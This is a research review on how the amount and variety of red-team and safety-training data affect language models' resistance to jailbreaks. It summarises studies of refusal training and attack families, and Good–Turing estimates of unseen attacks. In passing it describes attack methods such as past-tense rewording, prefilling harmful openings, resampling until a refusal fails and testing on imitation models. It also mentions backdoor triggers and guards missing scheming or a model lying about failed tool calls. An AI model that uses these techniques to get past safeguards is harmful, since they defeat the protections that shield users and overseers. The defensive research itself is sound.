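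Any trend with model size may partly reflect the choice of attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Using the same attacking model on targets of every size can therefore make large targets look safer than they would be against an equally capable attacker.

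### Training at several sizes

Comparing finished models can't show how many examples each one needed. Finding out requires running the same training on models of several sizes, which few people have done. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) comes closest for jailbreaks. Its classifiers, which are separate from the chat model they guard, were trained from Claude 3 Sonnet models of five sizes on the same amount of data. At a fixed rate of false alarms, larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks. In a separate test on classifiers of one size, those trained on more data also caught more attacks. Both results agree with Howe and colleagues, but they still concern classifiers.

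Larger models aren't always more robust than smaller ones trained on the same data. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models, which score a chat model's answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three were trained on 26 million human or machine preferences between answers, apparently without adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and one type of attack worked better as size increased. So a larger model may benefit more from training on adversarial examples without gaining any robustness from ordinary ones.

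*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training against an attacker that keeps adapting made Qwen2.5 chat models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters safer. This shows that the method works at several sizes, but not how many examples each size needs to reach the same target. Canale searched the literature for direct measurements of that number, for any type of unsafe behaviour, and found none.

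Canale then ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this time using the same training recipe at every size. The pilot originally included jailbreaks, but Canale dropped them before registering the study. A model ten times larger needed about 9% as many examples to stop giving false answers, and 30% as many to stop choosing answers that express risky aims, such as gaining power. The reduction was small and uncertain for a third behaviour, agreeing with whatever opinion the user states.

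These figures look better than the one for spam, but the advantage is smaller on closer inspection. Large models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When the goal was to halve each model's own error rate, a model ten times larger needed 0.37 times as many examples, compared with 0.12 times for the original goal measured in the same way. For risky aims, most of the saving came from the smallest models, and a fit to only the models with at least 3 billion parameters gives a figure of about 0.5. The models also only had to choose between two given answers, which is much closer to classification than to writing a refusal.

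The pilot's last experiment most closely resembles a jailbreak. Canale trained Qwen2.5 chat models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to give a hostile reply whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove this behavior with safety training. When half of the safety training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every size. When none did, 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of the five models, including the two largest.

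## How many examples teach a model to refuse

Several hundred examples are enough to teach a model to refuse most plain harmful requests, but a model trained on tens of thousands of plain examples can still answer more than half of disguised harmful requests. Canale's trigger experiment showed a similar contrast.

### Hundreds of refusals, thousands of attacks

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with an answer from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Without these examples, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Its answers became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful without reducing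 the model's general ability. With 2,000, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that resembled harmful ones.

Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions. The researchers did not test jailbreaks, but they expected skilled attackers to find some that worked.

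Collections of attacks were already much larger. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 paid crowdworkers to get language models to say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless an answer is. To collect enough choices, they had workers make 17,739 of the attempts on a single model with 52 billion parameters.

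The data could teach less than the total number of attempts suggests, because about 50 workers made roughly 80% of them, and some used a template, changing only a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues also found that role-play attacks, which were missing from the released data, worked on their model trained with reinforcement learning. They didn't vary the amount of data, so their results can't show how many attempts were needed.

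### WildJailbreak's volume curves

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) varied the amount of training data. It introduced WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers. About 50,000 are plain harmful requests, 83,000 are disguised harmful ones, and the rest are harmless requests that resemble one or the other. Language models made the disguised requests by rewriting plain ones with two to seven tactics, drawn from about 5,700 kinds found in logs of real chatbot conversations.

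The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had no safety training on 150,000 ordinary instructions plus 2,000 to 60,000 safety examples. About half of the safety examples were harmless requests with helpful answers. The table shows the share of test prompts that got a harmful answer. The generated disguises come from the same program as the training data, while people outside the project wrote the templates in the last column.

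| Safety examples | Plain requests | Generated disguises | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| 2,000 plain | 7.5% | 64.0% | 57.7% |
| 60,000 plain | 0.6% | 57.0% | 46.3% |
| 2,000 disguised | 32.1% | 10.8% | 42.0% |
| 60,000 disguised | 15.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 2,000 mixed | 6.9% | 9.5% | 33.7% |
| 10,000 mixed | 5.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| 20,000 mixed | 4.4% | 4.6% | 23.0% |
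| 40,000 mixed | 4.4% | 4.5% | 12.3% |
| 60,000 mixed | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Plain examples alone were a very poor defence against disguises. Increasing their number from 2,000 to 60,000 lowered the failure rate on generated disguises by only seven percentage points. The smallest mixed set, with about 500 disguised harmful requests and 500 plain ones, brought the rate down to 9.5%, compared with 57.0% for a set with about 30,000 plain harmful requests. Disguised examples alone weren't enough either, since a model trained on 60,000 of them still answered almost one in six plain harmful requests.

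With mixed training, 2,000 examples brought failures on plain requests below 7%. It took 10,000 examples to do the same for generated disguises, and failures on human-written templates stayed above 12% even with 60,000. Disguised requests therefore needed about five times as much data as plain ones when the test attacks resembled the training attacks, and more than thirty times as much when they didn't.

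The first 2,000 mixed examples cut the failure rate on generated disguises by 63 percentage points, and the next 58,000 cut it by only 7 more. Those later examples still reduced the remaining failures by a factor of four. If the failure rate fell steadily between 2,000 and 60,000 examples, halving it took about five times as much data each time.

Improvement on the human-written templates stopped at around 40,000 examples. The rise in the failure rate from 12.3% to 14.3% means little because that test has only 300 prompts. In a larger run with 200,000 safety examples and twice as many ordinary instructions, the failure rate was 1.7% on generated disguises but 14.0% on the templates.

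These numbers apply to one small model from 2023 and one way of writing refusals. Other public safety datasets did much worse with the same base model and ordinary instructions. Adding three of them raised failures on plain requests from 59.1% to 66.0%. The researchers suspect this is because much of that data consists of pairs of answers, and the preferred answer in a pair may still be poor.

### Why small sets look sufficient

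A small set of safety examples can look sufficient when the test resembles it. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *STAR-1* (2025) reports training five such models on it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested one of these models, with 7 billion parameters, on long texts that contained harmful aims. The model answered safely every time the text stated the aim outright, but 45% of its answers were unsafe when it had to infer the aim from scattered fragments. With SafePATH, another safety method, all answers were safe when the aim was stated and 18% were unsafe when it was fragmented.

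A refusal can also be easy to imitate. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models by measuring how much each pair's next-token predictions differed at every position in a harmful answer. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

To see why that can be enough, split a harmful answer h to a request x into its first token, h₁, and the rest:

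P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by making the model less likely to begin one. The model can remain as likely as before to continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

Neither common form of training does much to prevent this. When people write refusals for a model to imitate, they don't begin with half a harmful answer and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, it rarely has a harmful continuation to penalise.

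A few opening words can make even a base model look safe. Before safety training, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started each answer with a short apology and refusal. When they instead supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained version continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With ten tokens, it did so 51.5% of the time. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few tokens.

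Adding more refusals of the same kind may not help. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that Tulu 3, a public training set of 939,000 examples, contains more than 100,000 refusals, and that many refusals in public datasets follow the same template. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which the answer often begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When the first five tokens of an answer were supplied, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of the GCG attack fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same requests, although none of the 256 examples contained a GCG string.

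Refusal can also depend on surface wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rewording requests in the past tense bypassed refusals almost every time on most models for topics such as hacking and fraud. It worked less often for harassment and disinformation, where the request usually contains words that show it is harmful. Future-tense rewordings got GPT-4o to comply with 61% of requests within twenty tries, compared with 88% for the past tense.

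They also found that progress in resisting known attacks didn't carry over to past-tense rewording. Attack strings generated with GCG on another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording, scored by the same judge, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

A known gap in refusals, such as past-tense rewording, takes little data to close. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 74% of harmful requests within twenty past-tense rewordings. After fine-tuning with 394 past-tense refusals, it complied with none of the new test requests when the refusals made up 5% of the training set, but with 24% when they made up only 2%. The effect therefore depends on the refusals' share of the training set as well as their number. The 5% mixture also raised over-refusal from 3% to 22%.

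### Recent studies that vary the amount

Few recent experiments change only the number of safety examples, and those that come close mostly find small effects. *R1-ACT* (2025) compares 1,000 and 40,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset for reasoning models. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a chat model on subsets of 80,000 examples in which the model drafts an answer and checks it before replying. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, and varies the share of successful attacks used in training. *PSRT* (2025) runs a similar test on guard models, which classify prompts and answers and don't write refusals.

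*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) starts with 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak and changes both which examples the model trains on and how many.

| Work | Model | Number of examples | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R1-ACT* | Four reasoning models | 1,000 or 40,000 | Average of three safety tests | Failure rates differ by 2 to 4 points |
| *Reasoned Safety Alignment* | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 100 to 5,000 | Several jailbreaks | Strong resistance from 500 examples |
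| *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* | OLMoE and a Qwen model | A quarter of the available attacks up to all of them | Several jailbreaks, including persuasion | A quarter to a half usually does about as well as all |
| *PSRT* | GuardReasoner guard models | 2,500 to 40,000 | Detection of harmful content | No significant gain |
| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Reasoning models | 700 selected or all 40,000 | Three safety benchmarks | Similar; 1.0% to 2.5% attack success with all 40,000 |

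The first row is the clearest case of a larger set adding little. Training on 40,000 SafeChain examples instead of 1,000 slightly lowered the failure rate on three of the four models and raised it on the fourth. Using different examples mattered far more. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average failure rate was 66.4% after training on 1,000 SafeChain examples and 11.0% after training on the 1,000 in STAR-1. Part of that gain came from general caution, since the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 98.4% to 66.8%.

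These flat curves don't contradict WildJailbreak's falling ones. The Qwen2.5 chat model had already had safety training, so 500 examples may only have adjusted existing behaviour, whereas the Llama 2 model had to learn refusal from scratch. Selecting 700 examples reduced the amount of training needed but not the amount of red-teaming, because a developer must have all 40,000 examples before choosing among them. Simpler selection methods needed 5,616 or 21,566 examples for similar results.

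*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes closest to varying only the number of safety examples. It increases the safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples while keeping the training and tests the same, but it reports over-refusal rather than resistance to jailbreaks. At every size, training on explanations of why a request is harmful led to less over-refusal than training on refusals.

### The best of several answers

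A model may fail to refuse even when it has seen enough examples. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained Llama 3.1 base models to refuse plain harmful requests and tested them on attacks that were not in the training data. They first took the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, then sampled up to 128 answers at random and kept the best. The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model, as shares of attacked requests.

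| Attack | 800 harmful requests, one answer | 5,000 harmful requests, one answer | 5,000, best of 8 | 5,000, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Published jailbreak templates | 31.5% | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| Pretended cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |

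The model could give a safe answer to most of the attacks it had failed to resist. A model with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The published templates succeeded against it 70% of the time when it gave one answer, but 13% of the time when the best of 128 answers was counted.

Adding more data of the same kind helped much less reliably. It helped against plain requests and requests reworded in the past tense, but attacks that used published templates succeeded more often. The increase for the persuasion attack could be chance, because that test has only 50 prompts. The cipher attack also became more effective on three other models, from Google, Mistral and Alibaba, after training on the larger set.

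The larger set doesn't isolate the effect of adding more harmful requests, because Wang and colleagues also increased the number of ordinary instructions from 2,500 to 30,000. The share of harmful requests in the mixture therefore fell from 24% to 14%. The additional instructions raised the smaller Llama model's score on school math problems from 8% to 63%, and a model that is better at following complicated instructions may also be better at following a complicated jailbreak.

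To explain the weak transfer, they use a standard bound for a model that trains on one kind of input and meets another. Stated informally, it is

error on new attacks ≤ error on training-type requests + d + λ,

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of input, and λ is the error that no model of this type can avoid. More plain requests mainly reduce the first term, which is already only a few percent. When the researchers plotted the internal representations, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but the unfamiliar attacks overlapped with the harmless ones. So d was still large.

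But keeping the best answer is a lenient test. A model that answers an attack safely only one time in twenty has a 96% chance of producing at least one safe answer in 64 tries. That answer is evidence that the model can respond safely, but not that it reliably recognises the harm. Attackers can also exploit this randomness by sampling until the model fails to refuse. By varying the sampling settings, Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from the safety-trained Llama 2 on 54.9% of requests.

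The defender also needs some way to recognise the best answer. Wang and colleagues gave their judge the undisguised request, which a deployed system doesn't have. Ganguli and colleagues had tested a system without that advantage in 2022. It sampled 16 answers from a model that had been prompted with examples of good behaviour but not trained to refuse, then used the preference model to choose the two least harmful to show. Crowdworkers found it the hardest of the four types of system to attack, although its answers were often evasive. The red-team data improved the choice between answers but didn't change the model that wrote them.

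Sampling several answers to an attack takes little effort and can help a developer decide whether to collect more data. If none of the answers is safe, the model may not recognise the request under its disguise, and the training data probably lacks examples of that disguise. If some are safe, the model can refuse but does so unreliably, and another thousand plain refusals may not help much. Wang and colleagues got much larger improvements from the same harmful requests by training the model to reason before it answers.

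*AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives stronger evidence that plain examples can be enough with a different form of training. Its method learns which of a model's attention heads to strengthen or weaken. These heads move information between tokens. Trained on plain harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, and adding human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. By contrast, in WildJailbreak's experiments, which adjusted the whole model to imitate refusals, leaving out disguised requests raised the failure rate on generated disguises from 2% to 57%.

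## How varied the attacks in the training data must be

Red-team data can vary in the harmful topic, such as fraud or weapons, in the attack family that disguises the request, such as role-play or past-tense phrasing, and in the combination of families within one prompt. Ten topics and 20 families make 200 pairings. Combining two families in a prompt adds 1,900 possibilities, and combining three adds 11,400.

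There are too many combinations of attack tactics for a dataset to cover them all. WildJailbreak draws on about 5,700 tactics, which form about 16 million pairs. Even if each of its 83,000 disguised harmful requests used seven tactics and no pair repeated, the requests would contain only 1.7 million of those pairs. Past-tense rewording works better on some topics than on others, so a developer whose data covers every family of attack still has to test each family on several topics.

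No dataset can cover every kind of attack, so the variety a developer needs depends on how well training on one kind protects against the others.

### Why one family can leave another untouched

Training corrects a model mainly where it still makes mistakes, so once a model refuses nearly every role-play attack in its training data, adding another thousand changes it little. If attack family i makes up a share qᵢ of all attacks and the model fails on a share eᵢ of that family, the overall failure rate is the sum of qᵢeᵢ. Suppose half of all attacks use role-play, the other half use the past tense, and the model fails on 40% of each. If training on role-play attacks doesn't reduce failures on past-tense ones, it can't lower the overall failure rate below 20%, however many examples the developer adds.

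A model can also learn a misleading cue. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on 85,164 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. Function calls, which are requests that a chat model sends to another program, always succeeded in the training data and always carried the label "safe". In one test set, the chat model lied about a call that had failed or a function that didn't exist. A guard with 9 billion parameters caught 0.6% of these conversations. More training conversations with successful calls would only have strengthened the link between function calls and the label "safe".

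When allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the same guard caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations that resembled its training data, but an average of only 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. Jailbreaks were one of those kinds, and it caught 46.3% of them. *Steering Beyond the Support* describes a similar weakness in defences that adjust a model's internal activations while it runs. When these defences learn from a fixed set of attacks, they fail on attacks outside it.

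### Estimating what a log has missed

A log of past attacks can show how much is missing from it. Suppose each new attack belongs to family i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks include none from family i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected share of future attacks from unseen families is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Nobody knows the pᵢ, but the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, can be calculated without them. It is the number of families seen exactly once, divided by n. If 300 families appear once in a log of 10,000 attacks, about 3% of future attacks will come from new families, as long as attackers keep drawing from the same distribution.

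This works because any attack in the log can be treated as if it arrived last. It would then have been new only if no other attack in the log belonged to its family, which is true of 300 of the 10,000. In the exact version, given in *Forking* (2026), the expected number of families seen once in n + 1 attacks, divided by n + 1, equals the sum above.

How quickly the unseen share falls depends on the rarest families. The table compares two cases in which common families make up 92% of attacks and rare ones the other 8%.

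| Attacks logged | Unseen share, 800 rare families | Unseen share, 80,000 rare families |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 7.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.05% | 7.6% |

Five times as much data nearly eliminates the unseen share in the first case but hardly reduces it in the second. A developer with 10,000 attacks can tell the two cases apart by counting the families that appear exactly once and exactly twice. About 290 families would appear once and 150 twice in the first case, compared with about 790 once and only 4 twice in the second.

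The estimate has some sampling error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound under which the chance that the true unseen share is more than t above its expected value is at most e^(−nt²). The same limit applies to being more than t below. For n = 10,000 attacks, the chance of a gap of more than two percentage points in a given direction is at most 1.8%. The count of families seen once adds its own error.

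A model may also need more than one example to learn a family. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to kinds of input that appear too few times for a model to handle reliably. With 800 rare families and 10,000 attacks, only 2.9% of future attacks come from families missing from the log, but almost the full 8% come from families with fewer than five examples.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a family. It is 100% if every wording is its own family, because every attack is then new, and practically zero if all jailbreaks are one family. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping by surface form puts paraphrases in separate families, which inflates the number of families seen once.

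Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, applied the same reasoning to 5,001 sessions of AI coding agents. They used a language model to describe the failures and grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure started at about 15% and fell slowly. Their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10%. The method lets a tester check the result after every session and stop as soon as it looks good. Doing this would invalidate an ordinary Good–Turing bound, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

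### When attackers look for gaps

The 3% in the example describes the attackers who produced the log, and training on that log changes which attacks people use. Suppose the developer trains until the model resists every family in the log. An attacker who chooses families as before now succeeds about once in 33 tries, and then has good reason to repeat what worked and tell others. As others copy it, the share of attacks from families missing from the log rises from 3% towards 100%.

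If attackers never use any family more than B times as often as before, the share of attacks from unseen families can't exceed 3% × B, or 30% when B = 10. Li and colleagues correct for a change in distribution similarly, by weighting each test session according to how much more or less common its task will be after release. This works only if those ratios are known and bounded. A developer facing attackers doesn't know them, though a tester who chose the test tasks may. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" when the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one observation to the next.

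An attacker's search for gaps may never appear in the developer's log. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained open models to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests. Attacks developed on the imitations then worked better on the imitated model than attacks developed on the open models before that training. An attacker could therefore make thousands of failed attempts on a private imitation and send the real model only the attack that works.

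Software testers have met a related problem with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated kinds of program behaviour like species in a rainforest and used the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often a fuzzer would find new ones. In 8.2 months of total running time on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based on what earlier ones had found. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and Liyanage, 2021) concluded that choosing inputs this way can make the estimated risk far too low, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who trusted the estimate might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

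Entries in red-team data are rarely independent draws, since people reuse templates and attack programs that learn by trial and error tend to settle on a narrow band of attacks, as Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* points out. Near-copies increase n without adding families seen once, so a repetitive log can look almost complete. The estimate is useful for deciding whether a red team has stopped finding new families, but it is little help in predicting the failure rate against someone determined to find a new attack.

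### Do new attacks recombine old skills?

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of skills found in earlier ones, which would make the problem more manageable. A skill is one part of an attack, such as inventing a fictional setting or claiming professional authority.

Covering every skill would take far less data than covering every combination of skills. Suppose there are 100 equally common skills and every attack uses three. In a log of 10,000 attacks, each skill would appear about 300 times, but the log could contain at most about 6% of the 161,700 possible sets of three. Almost every future attack would be a new combination of skills already in the log.

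*Adversarial Déjà Vu* tests the hypothesis in time order. This is a harder test than a random split, which can put close relatives of the same attack in both the training and test sets. The paper reports that combinations of a few earlier skills can describe later attacks, and that the descriptions improve as the list of skills grows. But a longer list will nearly always improve the descriptions, and describing an attack well doesn't show that a model will refuse it. The more relevant result is that training on combinations of skills improved resistance to attacks left out of training.

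Covering skills one at a time would be enough only if a model that resists each skill also resists them together. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, a plain harmful request scores 5, and each skill lowers the score by 2. The model refuses requests with one skill (score 3) or two (score 1), but complies with three (score −1). Tests of single skills would find no failures. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report that combining individually defended techniques raised attack success on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from one of seven harm categories (14.3%) to five (71.4%).

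So training data should include combinations, even if it can't include them all. WildJailbreak does this, but the model from its largest training run still failed 14% of the time on jailbreak templates written by people. Either those templates used skills missing from the 5,700 tactics, or the small model trained on them hadn't learned to handle unfamiliar combinations.

### Controlled tests of variety

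Feng and colleagues tested whether variety itself helps a guard recognise a new kind of failure. For each of their seven kinds, they compared two ways of using the other six. In the first, they trained six guards, each on the original data plus one of the six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any guard flagged it. In the second, they trained a single guard on the original data plus all six kinds. Both approaches benefit if one of the six resembles the seventh, so a better result from the single guard would suggest that it had learned something from the mixture that it could not have learned from any one kind.

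The single guard did much better at catching tool use that a model hides from its user and scheming, in which a model notices that it is being tested and plans around it. On most of the other kinds, the two approaches caught similar shares. The comparison may understate the value of variety, because each of the six guards can raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guard flags 1%.

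*AttentionSwitch* seems to show that the variety of attacks hardly matters. Its experiments used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless training examples and changed where the harmful ones came from. The table gives averages over five chat models and nine kinds of test prompt.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.44% | 10.32% |
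| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| 15 requests with GCG strings | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| 5 of each | 96.58% | 10.08% |

The mixed set did no better than the human-written jailbreaks or the GCG strings alone. But a mixture with five examples of each kind is a weak test of variety. After training on the mixed set, the DeepSeek model rejected 73% of human-written jailbreaks, even though the set contained five of them. After training on plain requests alone, it rejected 93%. With so few examples, which ones are in the set may matter more than what kind they are.

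The studies also started with different kinds of models. The five chat models in *AttentionSwitch* had already learned to refuse, and their original versions rejected between 43% and 87% of the test prompts, so training only had to reinforce those refusals. Feng and colleagues' guards and WildJailbreak's base model had to learn what counts as unsafe from the training data.

The tests also measure different kinds of novelty. Six of the nine kinds of prompt in *AttentionSwitch* contain optimised token strings. The other three are plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and prompts that another language model refines by trial and error. The nine kinds therefore cover only about three families of disguise, all applied to requests that the models would usually refuse if asked plainly. If these disguises all work by weakening the same internal refusal signal, strengthening that signal could help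 against all of them. Feng and colleagues mostly varied the wrongdoing itself. There is no particular reason to expect a guard that has learned to spot dangerous instructions to flag flattery or a lie about a failed function call.

*AttentionSwitch* also trains only about 10,000 parameters and leaves the original model unchanged, so it is less able to memorise the quirks of its training attacks than a method that retrains the whole model.

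Its defence was weaker against attackers who adapted to it. With 15 plain harmful requests as training data, the defended models rejected 96.44% of the fixed attacks but 85.23% of the attacks that a program had developed against them, so the share that got through was about four times as high. Training data with little variety was enough to resist a fixed list of mostly similar attacks, but it left weaknesses that a search could find.

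### Measuring variety

One way for developers to tell whether new red-team data adds anything is to measure its embedding distance from the existing training data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model, and texts that the model treats as similar have embeddings close together. A new attack far from everything in the training set should, in principle, be one the model hasn't learned to handle.

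Feng and colleagues offer some support for this. In a plot of one guard's internal activations, ordinary safe and unsafe conversations lay roughly along a line. Sycophancy (extreme flattery) and attempts to control the user were near that line, while insecure code and false claims about function calls were far from it. Another guard, built on a different model, caught 50% of the sycophantic conversations and 83% of the controlling ones, but less than 3% of those in the distant sets. Distance from the line therefore roughly predicted where a guard would fail, although seven test sets are too few to establish a rule.

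Distance from the training data can also make an attack look more or less new than it is. A detector that flagged conversations far from the training data raised false alarms on 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to its reference data cut this to 7.6%. A translated red-team prompt could therefore look very new without containing a new trick. Conversely, Feng and colleagues point out that a model's activations can merge distinctions that never mattered in its training, so an attack may look familiar because the activations don't capture what is different about it.

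Another weakness of perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, is that it averages over all the tokens. It detected sycophantic answers well because many of their words were unusual, but a single false statement about a function call barely changed the average.

Counting attack families is simpler, but the count depends on how researchers group the attacks, and a higher count doesn't reliably predict robustness. In *AttentionSwitch*, harmful examples from three sources worked no better than examples from one. Feng and colleagues added six kinds of failure to the training data for their guards, which helped on some unfamiliar kinds but not on most.

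Angell and colleagues studied how jailbreaks transfer between models by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests and collecting ten answers to each from 20 open models. An attack was more likely to work on a second model if it had worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Red-teaming several similar models may therefore keep turning up the same weaknesses. The experiment didn't test whether attacks that transfer make better training data.

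The most direct way to measure variety is to train on one family of attacks and see how much the failure rate falls on another. This follows from a definition that Li and colleagues allow, in which a failure counts as new only if existing fixes wouldn't prevent it. By that standard, two attacks belong in the same family if training on either protects against both, regardless of how similar they look. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, training on one of the two sets about deceptive function calls improved detection of the other, so the two sets add less variety than their separate names suggest.

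This measure needs a training run for every family of attacks, and its results may not hold for a different model. But it reveals differences that a person would miss, such as that protection against strings added to the end of a prompt doesn't extend to strings added to the front.

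## Getting more robustness from each training example

A developer who can't collect more attacks can still change what a model learns from each harmful request. Researchers have tried training on short attacks, attacking the model's internal representations instead of its text, training on disguised pairs and harmful openings, and teaching the model to reason from a rule.

### Training on short attacks

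Long attack strings break models more often than short ones but are harder to find, so it would save effort if a model trained on short strings also resisted long ones. Fu and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a one-layer linear transformer, a much simplified relative of a language model, on a regression task.

Each prompt in this task contains N worked examples. An example consists of a list of d numbers, x, and a label y = w·x. The weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples before it can predict the label of a final, unlabelled x. An attacker adds M more examples and may move each added x by a distance of up to ε to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The model trains against M_train such examples and later faces M_test. If neither number is much larger than N, and ε is about √d, the expected squared error under attack is at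 most of order

d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴.

The bound depends on attack length only through (√M_test / M_train)⁴, where M_test is the length of the attacks at test time and M_train is the length used in training. If the test attacks become four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the bound the same.

Fu and colleagues conclude that training on attacks of length about √M is enough to resist attacks of length M. Their bound supports a weaker claim, because its last term also contains N². If N and M_test are both 100, the last term, ignoring constants, is 10,000 when M_train is 10, 625 when it is 20, and 1 when it is 100. The square root describes how the two lengths can grow together, but it doesn't show that training on 10 altered examples protects against 100. The proof also replaces the worst-case training loss with a simpler formula that is never smaller, because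 the exact worst attack was too hard to work out.

This model applies to language models only by analogy. A token can be represented as a vector with a single 1 among zeros, so swapping a filler token for an attack token moves the vector by a distance of √2, much as the regression attacker moves an example by up to ε. But the regression attacker only has to cause a wrong number, while a jailbreak has to produce a particular harmful answer, and nothing in the regression task corresponds to a refusal. The theorem is therefore a reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't predict the result.

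Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on adversarial strings of 5 to 50 tokens, generated with the GCG attack. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests with strings of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token strings cut attack success rates by at least 30% in every setting, even when the test strings were six times as long. For GCG attacks, the success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7, where M_test and M_train are the lengths of the test and training strings.

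Using shorter strings saved a modest amount of time. Training took 12 to 14 hours with 20-token strings, about a third less than the 18 to 20 hours with 50-token strings. Even 5-token strings took 9 to 10 hours, so much of the training time does not depend on string length.

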